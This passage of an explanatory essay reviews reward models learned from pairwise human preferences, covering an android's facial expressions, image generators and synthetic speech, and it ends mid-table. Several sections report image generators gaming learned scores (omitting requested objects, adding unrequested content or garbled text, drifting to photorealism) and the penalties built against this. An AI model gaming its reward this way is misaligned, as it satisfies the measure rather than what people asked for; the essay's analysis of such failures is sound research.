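2. Their difference, *o* = *s*(A) − *s*(B), therefore lies between −1 and 1.
3. The logistic function rises with *o*, so the predicted probability lies between 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 and e/(1 + e) = 0.73.

(This assumes that the code matches the published description.)

Even if every rater prefers smile A to smile B, HAPI can't give A more than a 73% chance of being preferred. Its probabilities are therefore badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the predictions come true. A model that is right 80% of the time but never more than 73% confident is underconfident. The loss on a pair with a clear winner also can't fall below 0.31.

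Pairwise accuracy isn't directly affected, because it depends only on which score is higher. A correct prediction counts the same whether the scores are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.99 and 0.01.

The limit may still make it harder to rank the best faces. A face at the top score of 1 has a predicted 50% chance of beating another face at the top and a 73% chance of beating one at the bottom, which averages about 62%. If a face wins more than about 62% of its comparisons in the training data, the loss keeps pushing its score towards 1, whether it is good or superb. With 100 faces and raters who agreed perfectly on their order, the loss would be lowest with the best 38 faces at 1, the worst 38 at 0 and the other 24 spread out in between.

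A real network won't reach that point exactly, so small differences between scores can preserve the order. But the softmax makes those differences hard to learn. Its output responds most strongly when the share is 0.5 and about 25 times more weakly when it is 0.99, so a comparison of two faces near the top barely moves either score. This is a drawback because the search is meant to find the best face. The simplest fix is to drop the softmax and subtract the raw outputs for the target emotion.

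### Agreement and accuracy

Yang and colleagues checked the rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two orderings of the same items are:

τ = (C − D) / N

C is the number of pairs that the two orderings rank the same way, D is the number they rank in opposite ways, and N is the total number of pairs. Identical orderings give 1, or 100%, and reversed orderings give −1.

They compared each ranking with the choices that had produced it and found 100% agreement. This was guaranteed, because the choices made in a merge sort cannot contradict each other.

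The useful comparison is between raters. If two raters put 3,960 of the 4,950 pairs in the same order and the other 990 in opposite orders, tau is 0.6. Six raters allow 15 such comparisons for each emotion. Yang and colleagues had the data for these comparisons but don't report them, so we can't tell whether the raters agreed on what makes a smile or a frightened look strong.

Without those figures, it is hard to judge the reward model's accuracy. HAPI gave the preferred face the higher score in more than 80% of held-out pairs for most emotions. If the test labels are single raters' choices and tau between raters is typically 0.6, the earlier formula gives a maximum accuracy between 80% and 89%, so HAPI is close to the limit. If tau is instead 0.9, the maximum is between 95% and 97%, and HAPI could still improve a lot. The limit also depends on how Yang and colleagues combined the six rankings,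 which they don't explain.

Yang and colleagues held out whole faces, 20 in each of five folds, and averaged the accuracy over the folds. However, they chose the training settings through preliminary tuning and describe no separate test set. If they tuned on the same faces, the reported accuracy is probably a little too high. All 100 faces also came from the old search, so the test doesn't show how well HAPI scores the new kinds of faces that its own search can produce.

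HAPI was more accurate than ResMaskNet for all six emotions, especially anger and disgust. This isn't very surprising, since ResMaskNet hadn't been trained on Nikola's face. The result shows that judgments of the android's own expressions are useful training data. To show that comparisons are better than ratings, Yang and colleagues would have needed to train a second model on ratings of the same 100 faces.

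### What people saw

For the final test, 33 people from a Yahoo crowdsourcing service each rated 36 photos, six for each emotion. Of each six, two showed the expert's prototype (one of them a repeat), two the best faces from the ResMaskNet search, and two the best faces from the HAPI search. People rated how intensely they perceived each of the six emotions in every photo, from 1 to 7.

The table gives the differences between the methods' average results for the target emotion. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

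| Emotion | HAPI minus classifier | HAPI minus expert | Classifier minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.037* | 0.066* | 0.029 |
| Disgust | 0.026 | 0.092* | 0.065* |
| Fear | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Happiness | 0.083* | 0.062* | −0.021 |
| Sadness | −0.014 | 0.055* | 0.069* |
| Surprise | 0.065* | 0.108* | 0.043* |

HAPI's faces beat the classifier-guided ones for anger, happiness and surprise, but not for disgust, fear or sadness. Happiness improved the most, which is encouraging because the classifier's bad smiles were the reason for the project. HAPI's faces also beat the expert's for every emotion except fear.

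A reward model can get much better at ranking existing outputs without leading to much better new ones. Disgust was one of the two emotions for which HAPI's pairwise accuracy improved most over ResMaskNet's, yet the disgust faces weren't significantly better.

It is unclear what scale the differences are on. They are very unlikely to be points on the 1–7 scale, because a gap of 0.04 points would almost certainly be too small to detect with 33 people. Yang and colleagues may have rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, in which case the gain of 0.083 for happiness is half a point on the original scale.

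They may also have used the normalised rating from the 2023 study, which divides the target emotion's rating by the sum of all the ratings for that photo. Suppose a smile gets 5 for happiness and 2 for each of the other five emotions, so its normalised rating is 5/15 = 0.333. If happiness stays at 5 and the other ratings fall to an average of 1.4, the normalised rating rises to 5/12 = 0.417. That is also a gain of 0.083, even though the smile looks no happier, only less mixed. The plain and normalised ratings led to similar conclusions in 2023, so the ranking of the methods may not depend on which was used, but the size of the improvement does.

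The survey also included only 12 of HAPI's faces, two for each emotion. The statistical test accounts for differences between people, but not for the possibility that another run of the search might have found better or worse faces. The advantage over the classifier for anger is the least secure of the three, because it passed only the 5% threshold and the test made no adjustment for trying six emotions.

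The classifier's smiles also did better against the expert's than in 2023, when they were significantly worse. In this survey the gap was small and not significant. The search was three times as long, which may have helped, or the 2023 result may have depended partly on the particular faces and people involved.

### Stronger or more realistic?

Yang and colleagues describe HAPI's expressions as "significantly more realistic and socially resonant" than the others. But their raters chose the stronger expression, and their survey measured intensity. No one judged whether a face looked realistic, natural or pleasant.

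The survey measured nearly the same quality as the comparisons, so it was a fair test of whether the learned score improved that quality. For three emotions, the learned score improved it more than the classifier's score did.

The comparison with the expert is less fair. The expert's faces followed a theory of what each emotion typically looks like, while HAPI searched for the most intense version it could find. This gave HAPI an advantage when the faces were compared on intensity.

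Yang and colleagues also returned to rating scales for the final check, even though they had used comparisons for training. They could instead have shown people a HAPI face next to a classifier-guided one and asked which was stronger, then which looked more natural. If people had judged the HAPI face stronger but less natural, the researchers would have known that the search had gone too far.

### Why fear and sadness didn't improve

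Yang and colleagues partly blame hardware for the limited results on fear and sadness, and propose repairing or upgrading the servo that pulls the corners of the lips. This is slightly puzzling, because pulling the corners up makes a smile, and happiness was where HAPI gained most over the classifier. A fault in this servo could still spoil a sad mouth, because it acts on the same spot as the actuator that pulls the corner down. But both searches found sad faces that beat the expert's, so the hardware did allow some improvement.

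Their other explanation is that the photos used to train ResMaskNet may not reflect how people in every culture show fear and disgust. HAPI's frozen branch still relies on features learned from those photos. The trainable branch could correct some of this, because HAPI's raters all worked or studied in Japan, but 100 faces may not have been enough.

There may also have been less room for improvement on sadness and disgust. In the 2023 study, faces with higher ResMaskNet scores for these emotions also got higher ratings from people, so the classifier was already a reasonable guide, which could explain why HAPI didn't beat it on them. This doesn't explain the result for fear, where the classifier had been a bad guide and HAPI still made no difference. Perhaps the raters disagreed about which faces looked most afraid. Calculating Kendall's tau between raters could have tested that.

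### Other work on robot faces

Yang and colleagues presented HAPI at a robotics conference in October 2025 and described it as the first attempt to apply methods inspired by human feedback to an android's facial expressions. Whether it was the first depends on how narrowly we define the method. In *Automatic Generation of Robot Facial Expressions with Preferences*, Tang, Cao and colleagues had already built a human-like robot and a general framework that automatically explores possible expressions, using feedback on how well they work.

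Later work with Nikola tested and selected expressions without a learned preference score. For *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* (2025), researchers prepared 63 expressions, including bitter smiles and hunger, and asked 121 people online whether photos of them were appropriate. On average, 82.5% of the people who saw an expression said yes. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, more than 600 visitors then described a situation to Nikola, and a language model picked the matching expression.

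In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026) expanded the collection to 676 expressions. Fourteen people talked freely with Nikola, then watched a recording and marked each expression as strange or not strange at that point in the conversation. Minato also worked on HAPI, but this system again used a language model to choose from existing faces. HAPI scores a photo without information about the conversation, so it couldn't judge whether an expression fit what someone had just said. For example, it could rate a broad smile as the strongest happy face even if that smile was the wrong response to a story about a lost dog.

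When Nikola's expression looked strange, people looked less at its mouth and moved their own mouths more. Fujii and colleagues hope that a robot could eventually use such reactions to adapt to the person it is talking to, without interrupting the conversation to ask for feedback. But the group of participants was small and the analysis was exploratory, so these reactions can't yet replace asking people.

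Hand-tuned faces are also hard to beat on a different robot. *Emo-H2A* (2026) uses the internal states of a language model to control a robot's face. When 20 people tried to name the emotion in silent videos, they were right 85.5% of the time for the generated expressions and 90.5% for static, hand-tuned faces, a significant difference. But when the emotion changed partway through a sentence, they chose the generated movement as the best match in 83.5% of trials and a single fixed expression in only 5%. HAPI's training and survey used only still photos, so they don't show whether its faces would look right in motion.

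## Reward models for generated images

HAPI learned to score one android's face from 100 photos. Researchers had already applied the same idea to a much larger and more varied set of pictures. *Deep Learning the City* (2016) describes Place Pulse 2.0, a project in which 81,630 online volunteers compared pairs of Street View photos and chose the place that looked safer, livelier, more boring, wealthier, more depressing or more beautiful.

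The volunteers made 1.17 million comparisons of 110,988 photos, so each photo appeared in about 21 comparisons, but only three or four for each question. That is too few to score each photo separately, so the researchers trained networks to predict which photo in a pair a volunteer would choose. The photos came from six continents, yet *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on them are poor at predicting how people perceive streets in developing regions.

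A street photo can be judged by itself, but a generated image must also be judged against its prompt. A beautiful picture of a cat is a bad response to a request for a dog, so the reward model needs both the image and the prompt.

### From a prompt and an image to a score

Most image reward models start from a backbone, a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures and text. The backbone can already recognise objects, styles and words, which would take far more comparisons to learn from scratch. The comparisons then teach the model which of those things people like.

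The simplest backbone is CLIP, which has one network for text and another for images. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. PickScore, the reward model from *Pick-a-Pic*, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and multiplies the total by a learned constant. If the totals for two images are 0.23 and 0.21 and the constant is 100, the scores are 23 and 21, and the model predicts an 88% chance that people prefer the first image.

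CLIP processes the prompt and the image separately until the last step. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses BLIP, which combines image and text features before a small network turns them into a score. HPSv3 puts a small network on top of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images).

The pairwise loss is the same as before, except that the network takes in the same prompt with each of the two images.

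*HPSv3* makes one change, which is to score each image with a normal distribution instead of a single number. Its network outputs the mean and standard deviation. The predicted probability that people prefer one image to the other is the logistic function of the difference in scores, averaged over both distributions. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 0, the predicted probability for the image with the higher mean is 88%. If both standard deviations are 1, it falls to about 82%. The network can therefore make less certain predictions for images that people find hard to judge, without moving their mean scores closer together.

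The new loss raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test set only slightly, from 76.3% with the ordinary RankNet loss to 76.9%. Replacing a backbone of 2 billion weights with one of 7 billion raised accuracy much more, from 66.3% to 76.9%.

### Who chose, and what they were asked

Xu and colleagues recruited raters through a professional company and trained them with written instructions. For each prompt, the raters rated four to nine images on how well they matched the text, how realistic and free of faults they were, and whether they were harmless. Then they ranked the images by overall preference. The rankings, collected over two months, yielded 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. The model learned only from the rankings, not from the separate ratings that helped explain them.

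ImageReward predicted 65.1% of held-out comparisons correctly, close to the 65.3% rate at which two of its raters agreed with each other. By the earlier formula, that level of agreement means the highest accuracy a model could reach on single votes is between 65% and 78%.

Pick-a-Pic collected comparisons from people making images for themselves. They typed a prompt into a web app, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. The researchers also tried forcing a choice and showing four images at once, but two images with a tie option gave the best agreement and kept people using the app longest. The training set has 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users.

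PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, while friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0%. Guessing would score 56.8%, because the test gives half a point when either the prediction or the user's choice is a tie, but not both. *Pick-a-Pic* calls PickScore's performance "superhuman", which overstates the result, because the human judges saw the prompt but didn't know what picture the user had in mind, and a gap of 2.5 points on 500 test pairs could easily be chance.

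The next dataset went back to hired raters. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 50 raters and seven people to check their work. They chose people without special training in art and asked them to rank images by preference, letting each person decide how to balance attractiveness against fit to the prompt. The dataset contains 798,090 choices. Many of the prompts came from a public collection in which 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite them in plain sentences.

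HPSv3's dataset is larger still, with 1.17 million comparisons. It adds images from newer generators, as well as high-quality photographs that extend the scale beyond the best generated pictures. Some of the data came from the screened raters described earlier, who made one overall choice for each pair. Some came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, who had picked their favourites from sets of four.

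The table shows pairwise accuracy for each model on each dataset's test set.

| Test set | CLIP, no preference training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's | 57.1% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic's | 60.8% | 61.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 72.8% or 65.1% |
| HPSv2's | 65.1% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| HPSv3's | 48.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 76.9% |

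The HPSv3 paper reports 72.8% accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, tested the released model with Pick-a-Pic's official method and got 65.1%. (A different team built HAPI.) The lower figure would put HPSv3 well behind PickScore, an older and much smaller model, at predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic users.

Accuracies on different test sets aren't comparable. ImageReward's accuracy is 9 points higher on HPSv2's test set than on its own, so HPSv2's must be easier. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed on 93% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 62% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. A test set with many pairs from generators of very different quality gives every reward model a high accuracy.

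Reward models also go out of date. HPSv2's accuracy falls from 83.3% on its own test to 65.3% on HPSv3's, which includes images from newer generators. HPSv3 itself scores 76.9% on that test, but a perfect model could score well above 90% if the test pairs met the dataset's threshold of 90% agreement.

Even so, moderate accuracy on single pairs can be enough to compare generators. *HPSv3* scored 11 generators on 12,000 prompts each, and its ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.94. Random errors on single images mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but errors that favour one style remain, and a generator trained on the score can exploit them.

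### A reward model trained on five million votes

Arena is a public website that ranks image generators by votes. People vote between images from two generators without knowing which made which. In October 2026, researchers at the company behind the site described how they turned these votes into a reward model and used it to improve two strong generators.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with votes cast from April 2025 to June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, which left about 5 million votes. Their reward model has a vision-language backbone with 27 billion weights and a single layer on top that outputs the Bradley–Terry score. They trained it on each vote once.

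During training, each image's brightness, contrast and saturation were randomly changed by up to 5%, its hue was shifted slightly, and faint noise was added to its pixels. People would hardly notice these changes, so their votes on the original images should still apply. Without the changes, a network might learn that images with a certain level of contrast tend to win, and a generator could then raise its score by adjusting the contrast of every picture.

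More votes made the reward model more useful, but with diminishing returns. Ban and colleagues trained the same generator using reward models trained on different numbers of votes, then had an AI model compare the resulting images with the original generator's. The trained generator won 54% of comparisons when its reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000, 61% with 500,000 and 64% with the full set.

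Those figures come from a combination of several scores. When the preference score was the only reward, the generator FLUX.2-dev won 51% of comparisons with its original version, even at its best point in training. It stayed competitive on beauty but increasingly left out things specified in the prompt. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single number, because a gain in beauty can offset a missing object, and beauty is easier to improve.

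They therefore added a score for requested content. Before training, a language model broke each of 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt. If a prompt asks for a round logo with the name of a channel, the questions include whether the image is a logo, whether it is round and whether the name is readable. A vision-language model answers the questions for each new image, and the score is the share of yes answers. Some questions depend on others, so if there is no logo, the question about its shape automatically counts as a no.

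This fixed the missing objects, but a generator can now get more yes answers by adding things that make the content obvious. One prompt was for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

A third score therefore checks for unwanted content, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. It applies only to prompts that leave little room for invention, about 31% of the total. For "cat in red moccasins", an extra flowerpot is a reasonable choice and carries no penalty. When Ban and colleagues applied this score to every prompt, the generator started removing details that people would have liked.

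The three scores have different scales, so they can't be added directly. For each score, Ban and colleagues subtract the average over the current batch of images and divide by the standard deviation. Then they add the three results with equal weights.

Finally, they looked through 205 cases in which the trained generator had done worse than the original. The generator repeatedly added garbled text nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for a drawing. They built a detector for each fault. If a detector finds its fault in an image with an above-average preference score, that score drops to the average. For example, a standardised score of 1.5 becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 doesn't change.

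The generator gets no extra reward for avoiding the tricks, because it can exploit any score it can raise. When Ban and colleagues instead rewarded it for passing the detectors, it won only 53% of comparisons, compared with 63% under the penalty.

The table shows how often FLUX.2-dev beat its original version after training with each combination, according to two AI judges.

| Scores used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
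|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% | 42% |
| Requested content only | 37% | 37% |
| Preference and requested content | 59% | 56% |
| The same, plus unwanted content on every prompt | 60% | 56% |
| The same, plus unwanted content on strict prompts only | 64% | 56% |
| The same, plus the hacking penalty | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66% | 57% |

Under both judges, combining preference and requested content worked much better than using either alone. The later refinements appear valuable in Gemini's judgments but nearly worthless in GPT-5.4's. The hacking penalty raised the overall win rate by no more than one percentage point under either judge, although it led to more wins on clean text and on following the prompt.

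People then judged the results in live, blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev's Elo score on the site rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct contests with its original version. Ideogram 4, already the best open generator on the site, gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of contests with its original version.

The human test is the strongest evidence in the paper because neither the voters nor the reward model's designers could favour a version. But it measures the choices of Arena's visitors, which is also what the reward model learned. Each result also comes from a single training run, so another run might have shown a larger or smaller gain.

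### Other ways to judge an image

A reward model can use an image generator as its backbone, since a generator must already represent what good images look like to make them. Yang and colleagues built DiT-Reward from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They add a tiny amount of noise to a finished image, because the generator was trained on noisy inputs, and run it through the generator with the prompt. A small network then turns the features from four of the generator's layers into a score.

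DiT-Reward was slightly more accurate than HPSv3 on all four test sets when trained on the same mixture of data, with 77.6% against 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set. It was also 1.65 times as fast at scoring images from a generator that stores them in the compressed form DiT-Reward uses, because they didn't have to be converted to pixels first.

HPSv3 and DiT-Reward learned from the same comparisons but had different weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on each model's score for a long time, HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to dull colours and faces that didn't belong in the picture. The raters' choices leave much of the scoring undetermined, and the rest depends on the model's backbone.

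Other models take both images at once, which lets them detect small differences but brings back the inconsistency that Tesauro avoided by scoring each backgammon position separately. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of posters in both orders. On the harder of their two test sets, the general model Qwen3-VL-Plus was right 99% of the time when one answer was correct and 14% when the other was, so it was mostly giving the same answer regardless of the posters. Their own two-image model, trained with the positions shuffled, was right 84% of the time in both cases.

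Seeing both posters didn't make that model more accurate overall. It got 83.8% on the harder posters, compared with 85.0% for a version that scored one poster at a time. The older scorers HPSv3 and PickScore got only 41% and 44% on these posters. Scores below 50% suggest that they consistently preferred something people disliked, perhaps attractive pictures with bad lettering. Lai and colleagues' models had the advantage of training on 70,000 pairs of posters, but AI models chose the winners in those pairs. Professional raters labelled only the test pairs.

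A third group of models writes out reasons before judging. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that takes the prompt and both images, writes a list of weighted criteria, and then scores each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion. For "a red mug to the left of a blue book", it might give the objects a weight of 0.5, their positions 0.3 and appearance 0.2. If image A scores 4, 1 and 4, its total is 3.1. If image B scores 4, 4 and 2, its total is 3.6, so the model prefers B even though A scores higher on appearance.

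Kan and colleagues compared the designs on the same tests. The last column covers only pairs where three experts agreed with the original label.

| Model | How it judges | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | One score per image | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | One score per image | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| UnifiedReward | No written reasoning | 57.9% | 69.2% | 72.8% |
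| UnifiedReward-Think | Reasons with fixed criteria | 65.5% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Reasons with criteria that vary | 69.2% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| RubricRM | Writes weighted criteria | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model, reasons | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

The models that reason do best, especially on MMRB2, but they also have newer backbones and different training data, which could explain part of their lead. RubricRM's backbone already got 66% on MMRB2 before any training on preferences, 6 points more than HPSv3. Lai and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly by training a scorer with and without a written analysis of each image. On HPSv3's test set, the analysis raised accuracy from 77.1% to 77.5%, and further training of the analysis raised it to 77.8%. On the easier posters, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.7%, but on MMRB2 it fell from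 60.5% to 59.6%.

Reasoning therefore seems to help most when a task has separate parts to check, such as lettering and layout, and very little with general preferences. RubricRM's written reasons also need some caution, because the examples it learned from may not give the raters' real reasons. Kan and colleagues made those examples by telling Gemini 3.1 Pro which image people had preferred and asking it for criteria and scores that fit.

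A single score per image is still the most practical choice for training a generator. Ban and colleagues made 24 images for each prompt at every training step. Scoring them takes 24 runs of the reward model, while comparing every pair would take 276, and a reasoning model would write an explanation in each run. Slower models make more sense for checking a finished generator or labelling difficult pairs.

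### What one number hides

Suppose a prompt asks for three objects. One image shows all three and looks ordinary, while another leaves one out and looks beautiful. If 60% of raters choose the beautiful one, its score will be about 0.4 higher. That difference doesn't indicate that an object is missing, so a generator trained to increase the score can learn to leave objects out when doing so makes the image look better.

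Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, explain the problem by splitting the score into two parts:

*s*(image, prompt) = *q*(image) + *m*(image, prompt).

Here *q* is the image's average score over all prompts, which mostly reflects its beauty. The remainder, *m*, reflects how well the image fits this particular prompt. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in both parts. If the better-matched image also tends to be prettier, the network can predict most choices from *q* without learning to measure the match accurately.

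To see whether this happens, Su and colleagues gave reward models the same image with a correct and an incorrect caption. The *q* part is the same for both captions, so it cancels out. On Winoground, where the two captions arrange the same things differently, PickScore scored the correct caption higher only 55% of the time and HPSv3 67%. The vision-language model they took to be HPSv3's starting point got 83%.

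They conclude that training on preferences damaged HPSv3's ability to understand images. The size of the damage is uncertain, because they compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL, while *HPSv3* names the earlier Qwen2-VL as the model's backbone. But they saw the same kind of damage when they trained a smaller model themselves on ImageReward's comparisons. Changing fewer of that model's weights reduced the damage only slightly.

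Su and colleagues got better results by adding pairs in which the image stays the same and the caption changes, for example from "a black mug with red liquid" to "a red mug with black liquid". They made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing collections of questions about images, so they needed no new raters, and mixed them with about 120,000 of ImageReward's comparisons. The resulting model was about as accurate as HPSv3 on ImageReward's test (66.3% against 66.8%) and much better at matching captions to images. When it picked the best of 50 images for prompts about counts, colours and positions, 78.1% of its picks were correct, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model.

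Realism is harder to separate because its value depends on the prompt. Raters may prefer realistic skin in a portrait, and a network can wrongly apply that preference to every image. After training with HPSv3's score, one generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background from a prompt for a flat, two-dimensional logo on a white one. Ban and colleagues found the same drift towards photographs with their much larger set of votes.

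Separate scores make such failures visible, but someone then has to decide how to weight them. Ban and colleagues weighted their three scores equally. This worked for both of their generators, but it doesn't show that people care equally about all three. A designer who needs a correct label on a bottle would probably give up a lot of beauty to get it, while someone making a bedroom poster might not.

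## Reward models for speech and music

Before researchers used pairwise models to improve synthetic voices, they used them to rank recordings of real people by emotion, for instance to find aggressive speech in surveillance audio. They usually rank clips on three scales: arousal (calm to excited), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (weak to strong).

### Making pairs from ratings of emotion

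Collections of emotional speech mostly contain ratings, not comparisons. Lotfian and Busso (2016), in *Practical Considerations on the Use of Preference Learning for Ranking Emotional Speech*, used conversations in which raters had tracked the speaker's emotion continuously on a scale from −1 to 1. They averaged the ratings for each speaking turn, then paired turns whose averages differed by more than a minimum gap and treated the turn with the higher average as the preferred one.

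The gap matters because averages of 0.30 and 0.34 from a handful of raters may differ only by chance. Lotfian and Busso checked this by leaving out one rater at a time and counting how often that rater ordered the pairs the same way as the others. As the gap widened, agreement generally rose and the number of usable pairs fell steeply, but most turns still appeared in at least one pair with a gap of 0.5, a quarter of the scale.

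Discarding some pairs still left enough for training, because about 1,343 training turns make some 901,000 possible pairs and accuracy stopped improving after roughly 5,000. But a model trained only on pairs that differ widely may never learn to order similar clips.

The model was a ranking support vector machine. It scores each clip with a weighted sum of acoustic measurements and is trained to score the preferred clip at least one point higher. It sorted turns into the calmer and more excited halves with 75.1% accuracy. A similar method that predicted the ratings got 65.5%, and one that learned the two halves directly got 68.1%.

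In *Ranking Emotional Attributes with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Parthasarathy, Lotfian and Busso replaced the weighted sum with RankNet. They trained it on 10,000 pairs from one collection of acted conversations and tested it on another collection with different actors. The table shows the percentage of clips ranked in the top and bottom 10% that belonged in the upper and lower halves of the raters' scores, where guessing would give 50%.

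| Scale | Ranking support vector machine | RankNet | Similar network, predicting ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 85.8% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Valence | 63.5% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| Dominance | 76.8% | 86.2% | 84.7% |

RankNet clearly beat the older ranking method on valence and dominance, but its lead over a network that predicted ratings was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from using a neural network rather than from training on pairs. Finding the extremes was also much easier than ordering the full set. Kendall's tau for valence was only 0.14, so RankNet put about 57% of pairs in the right order.

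A minimum gap of 1 or 2 points on the five-point scale worked best. With no gap, or a gap of 3, accuracy fell.

Later studies looked for better pairs in the same kind of ratings. Parthasarathy and Busso (2018), in *Preference-Learning with Qualitative Agreement for Sentence Level Emotional Annotations*, compared individual ratings instead of averages. Suppose four raters give one sentence 4, 3, 5 and 3, and six raters give another 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4. If each rating of the first sentence is compared with each rating of the second, 15 of the 24 comparisons favour the first, 2 favour the second and 7 are ties. The first sentence wins 62.5% of the comparisons, which is above their 60% threshold, so they keep the pair. RankNet trained on these pairs ranked clips significantly better than RankNet trained on averages, though the gain was small.

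Reddy Naini, Salman and Busso (2023), in *Preference Learning Labels by Anchoring on Consecutive Annotations*, came closer to a real comparison. They paired only clips that the same rater had scored one after the other, because they reasoned that people judge each clip against the previous one. This gave 204,000 training pairs for arousal. Requiring at least two raters to share the preference left 43,000 pairs, and requiring three raters for the pair left 21,000.

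The set of 43,000 pairs worked best for arousal. On test pairs made from average ratings, RankNet reached a tau of 0.504 when trained on this set and 0.482 when trained on pairs made from average ratings. A project that already has ratings should therefore check whether it also has the order in which each rater gave them.

### A small field

In their 2025 review, Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to sound. Half of these were about recognising emotion. Nine, all from 2021 or later, were about generating sound.

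Human judgments are scarce even in recent work. The review lists the training signals of 11 systems from 2021 onwards, and only four used human judgments. Three used automatic measures, and the other four used manufactured pairs, for example by assuming that speech with the intended emotion is better than speech with a different one.

### Why older measures make poor targets

Word error rate, the share of words that a transcription program gets wrong, is the most common automatic measure of synthetic speech. For Chinese, researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

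This measure can catch speech that nobody would understand, but it can't rank good recordings. *REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule of always preferring the clip with fewer wrong characters. The rule matched people's choices for 19% of pairs with clear differences and 7% of pairs with subtle ones. It probably scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the two clips often had the same number of errors and each tie counted as a miss. In the subtle pairs, the program got only 1.3% of characters wrong, so there were very few errors to compare.

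The error rate can fall while speech gets worse. In an example from the review by Broukhim and colleagues, a synthesiser called Seed-TTS learned to speak slowly and pronounce words too carefully. Its developers' results suggested that it is better to match the error rate of human speech than to minimise it. But two other studies in the review found that listeners gave better ratings to speech with lower error rates, so the measure may still be useful while a synthesiser makes many mistakes.

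Signal-based measures such as PESQ are poorly suited to synthesised speech. PESQ uses a model of human hearing to compare a damaged recording with the original. This works for telephone lines, where an original exists, but a synthesiser can say a sentence well in many ways, so no single recording is the correct answer. The review also cites evidence that PESQ matches listeners' judgements poorly when a neural network produces the sound.

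The third kind of measure is a network that learns from listeners' ratings to predict the mean opinion score. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used predictors, NISQA and UTMOSv2, on dialogues from a synthesiser at Meta. The correlations with people's ratings were −0.17 and −0.19, so the predictors tended to give slightly higher scores to the dialogues that people liked less. On dialogues from a second system, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20. One possible reason for these weak correlations is that recordings from a single modern synthesiser differ little in noise and distortion, which leaves the predictors to score differences in delivery.

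Researchers often treat these predictors as a rough check. *Motion-Omni* (2026) describes a system that generates speech and body movement together. It reports UTMOSv2 scores because word error rate measures only intelligibility, but notes that these scores do not replace a listening test.

### Recent reward models for speech

Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed the shortage of human comparisons with *SpeechJudge*, a collection of 99,000 pairs of recordings. The recordings cover several languages and speaking styles and come from a range of synthesisers that can imitate a voice from a short sample. People judged which recording in each pair sounded more natural.

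Their generative reward model is an audio language model, which takes in sound as well as text. Given both recordings, it writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. It first learned to imitate reasoning written by another audio model and was then trained further with reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues used part of this collection to train REAL, which must identify where in a recording each difference occurs. To make the training examples, two audio models analyzed each pair separately, while a third program determined when each character was spoken. A language model compared their results and had the audio models reanalyze any passage on which they disagreed. The resulting report might link an awkward pause at a particular second to the verdict.

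Song and colleagues discarded every report whose verdict differed from the human choice, leaving 11,947 Chinese pairs. This filter doesn't check the reasons for the verdict, so it can keep a report that has the right verdict but cites the wrong pause as the flaw.

The tests of REAL used 400 pairs of clearly different recordings from SpeechJudge's test set and 207 new pairs from four strong synthesisers. Ten people judged each new pair on pronunciation, naturalness, human-likeness and expressiveness together, and the test kept only pairs for which at least seven preferred the same recording. The table shows how often each model chose the recording that people preferred. UniSRM is another speech reward model, and MiMo-Audio is the model REAL started from.

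| Model | Clear differences | Subtle differences |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 68.4% | 54.0% |
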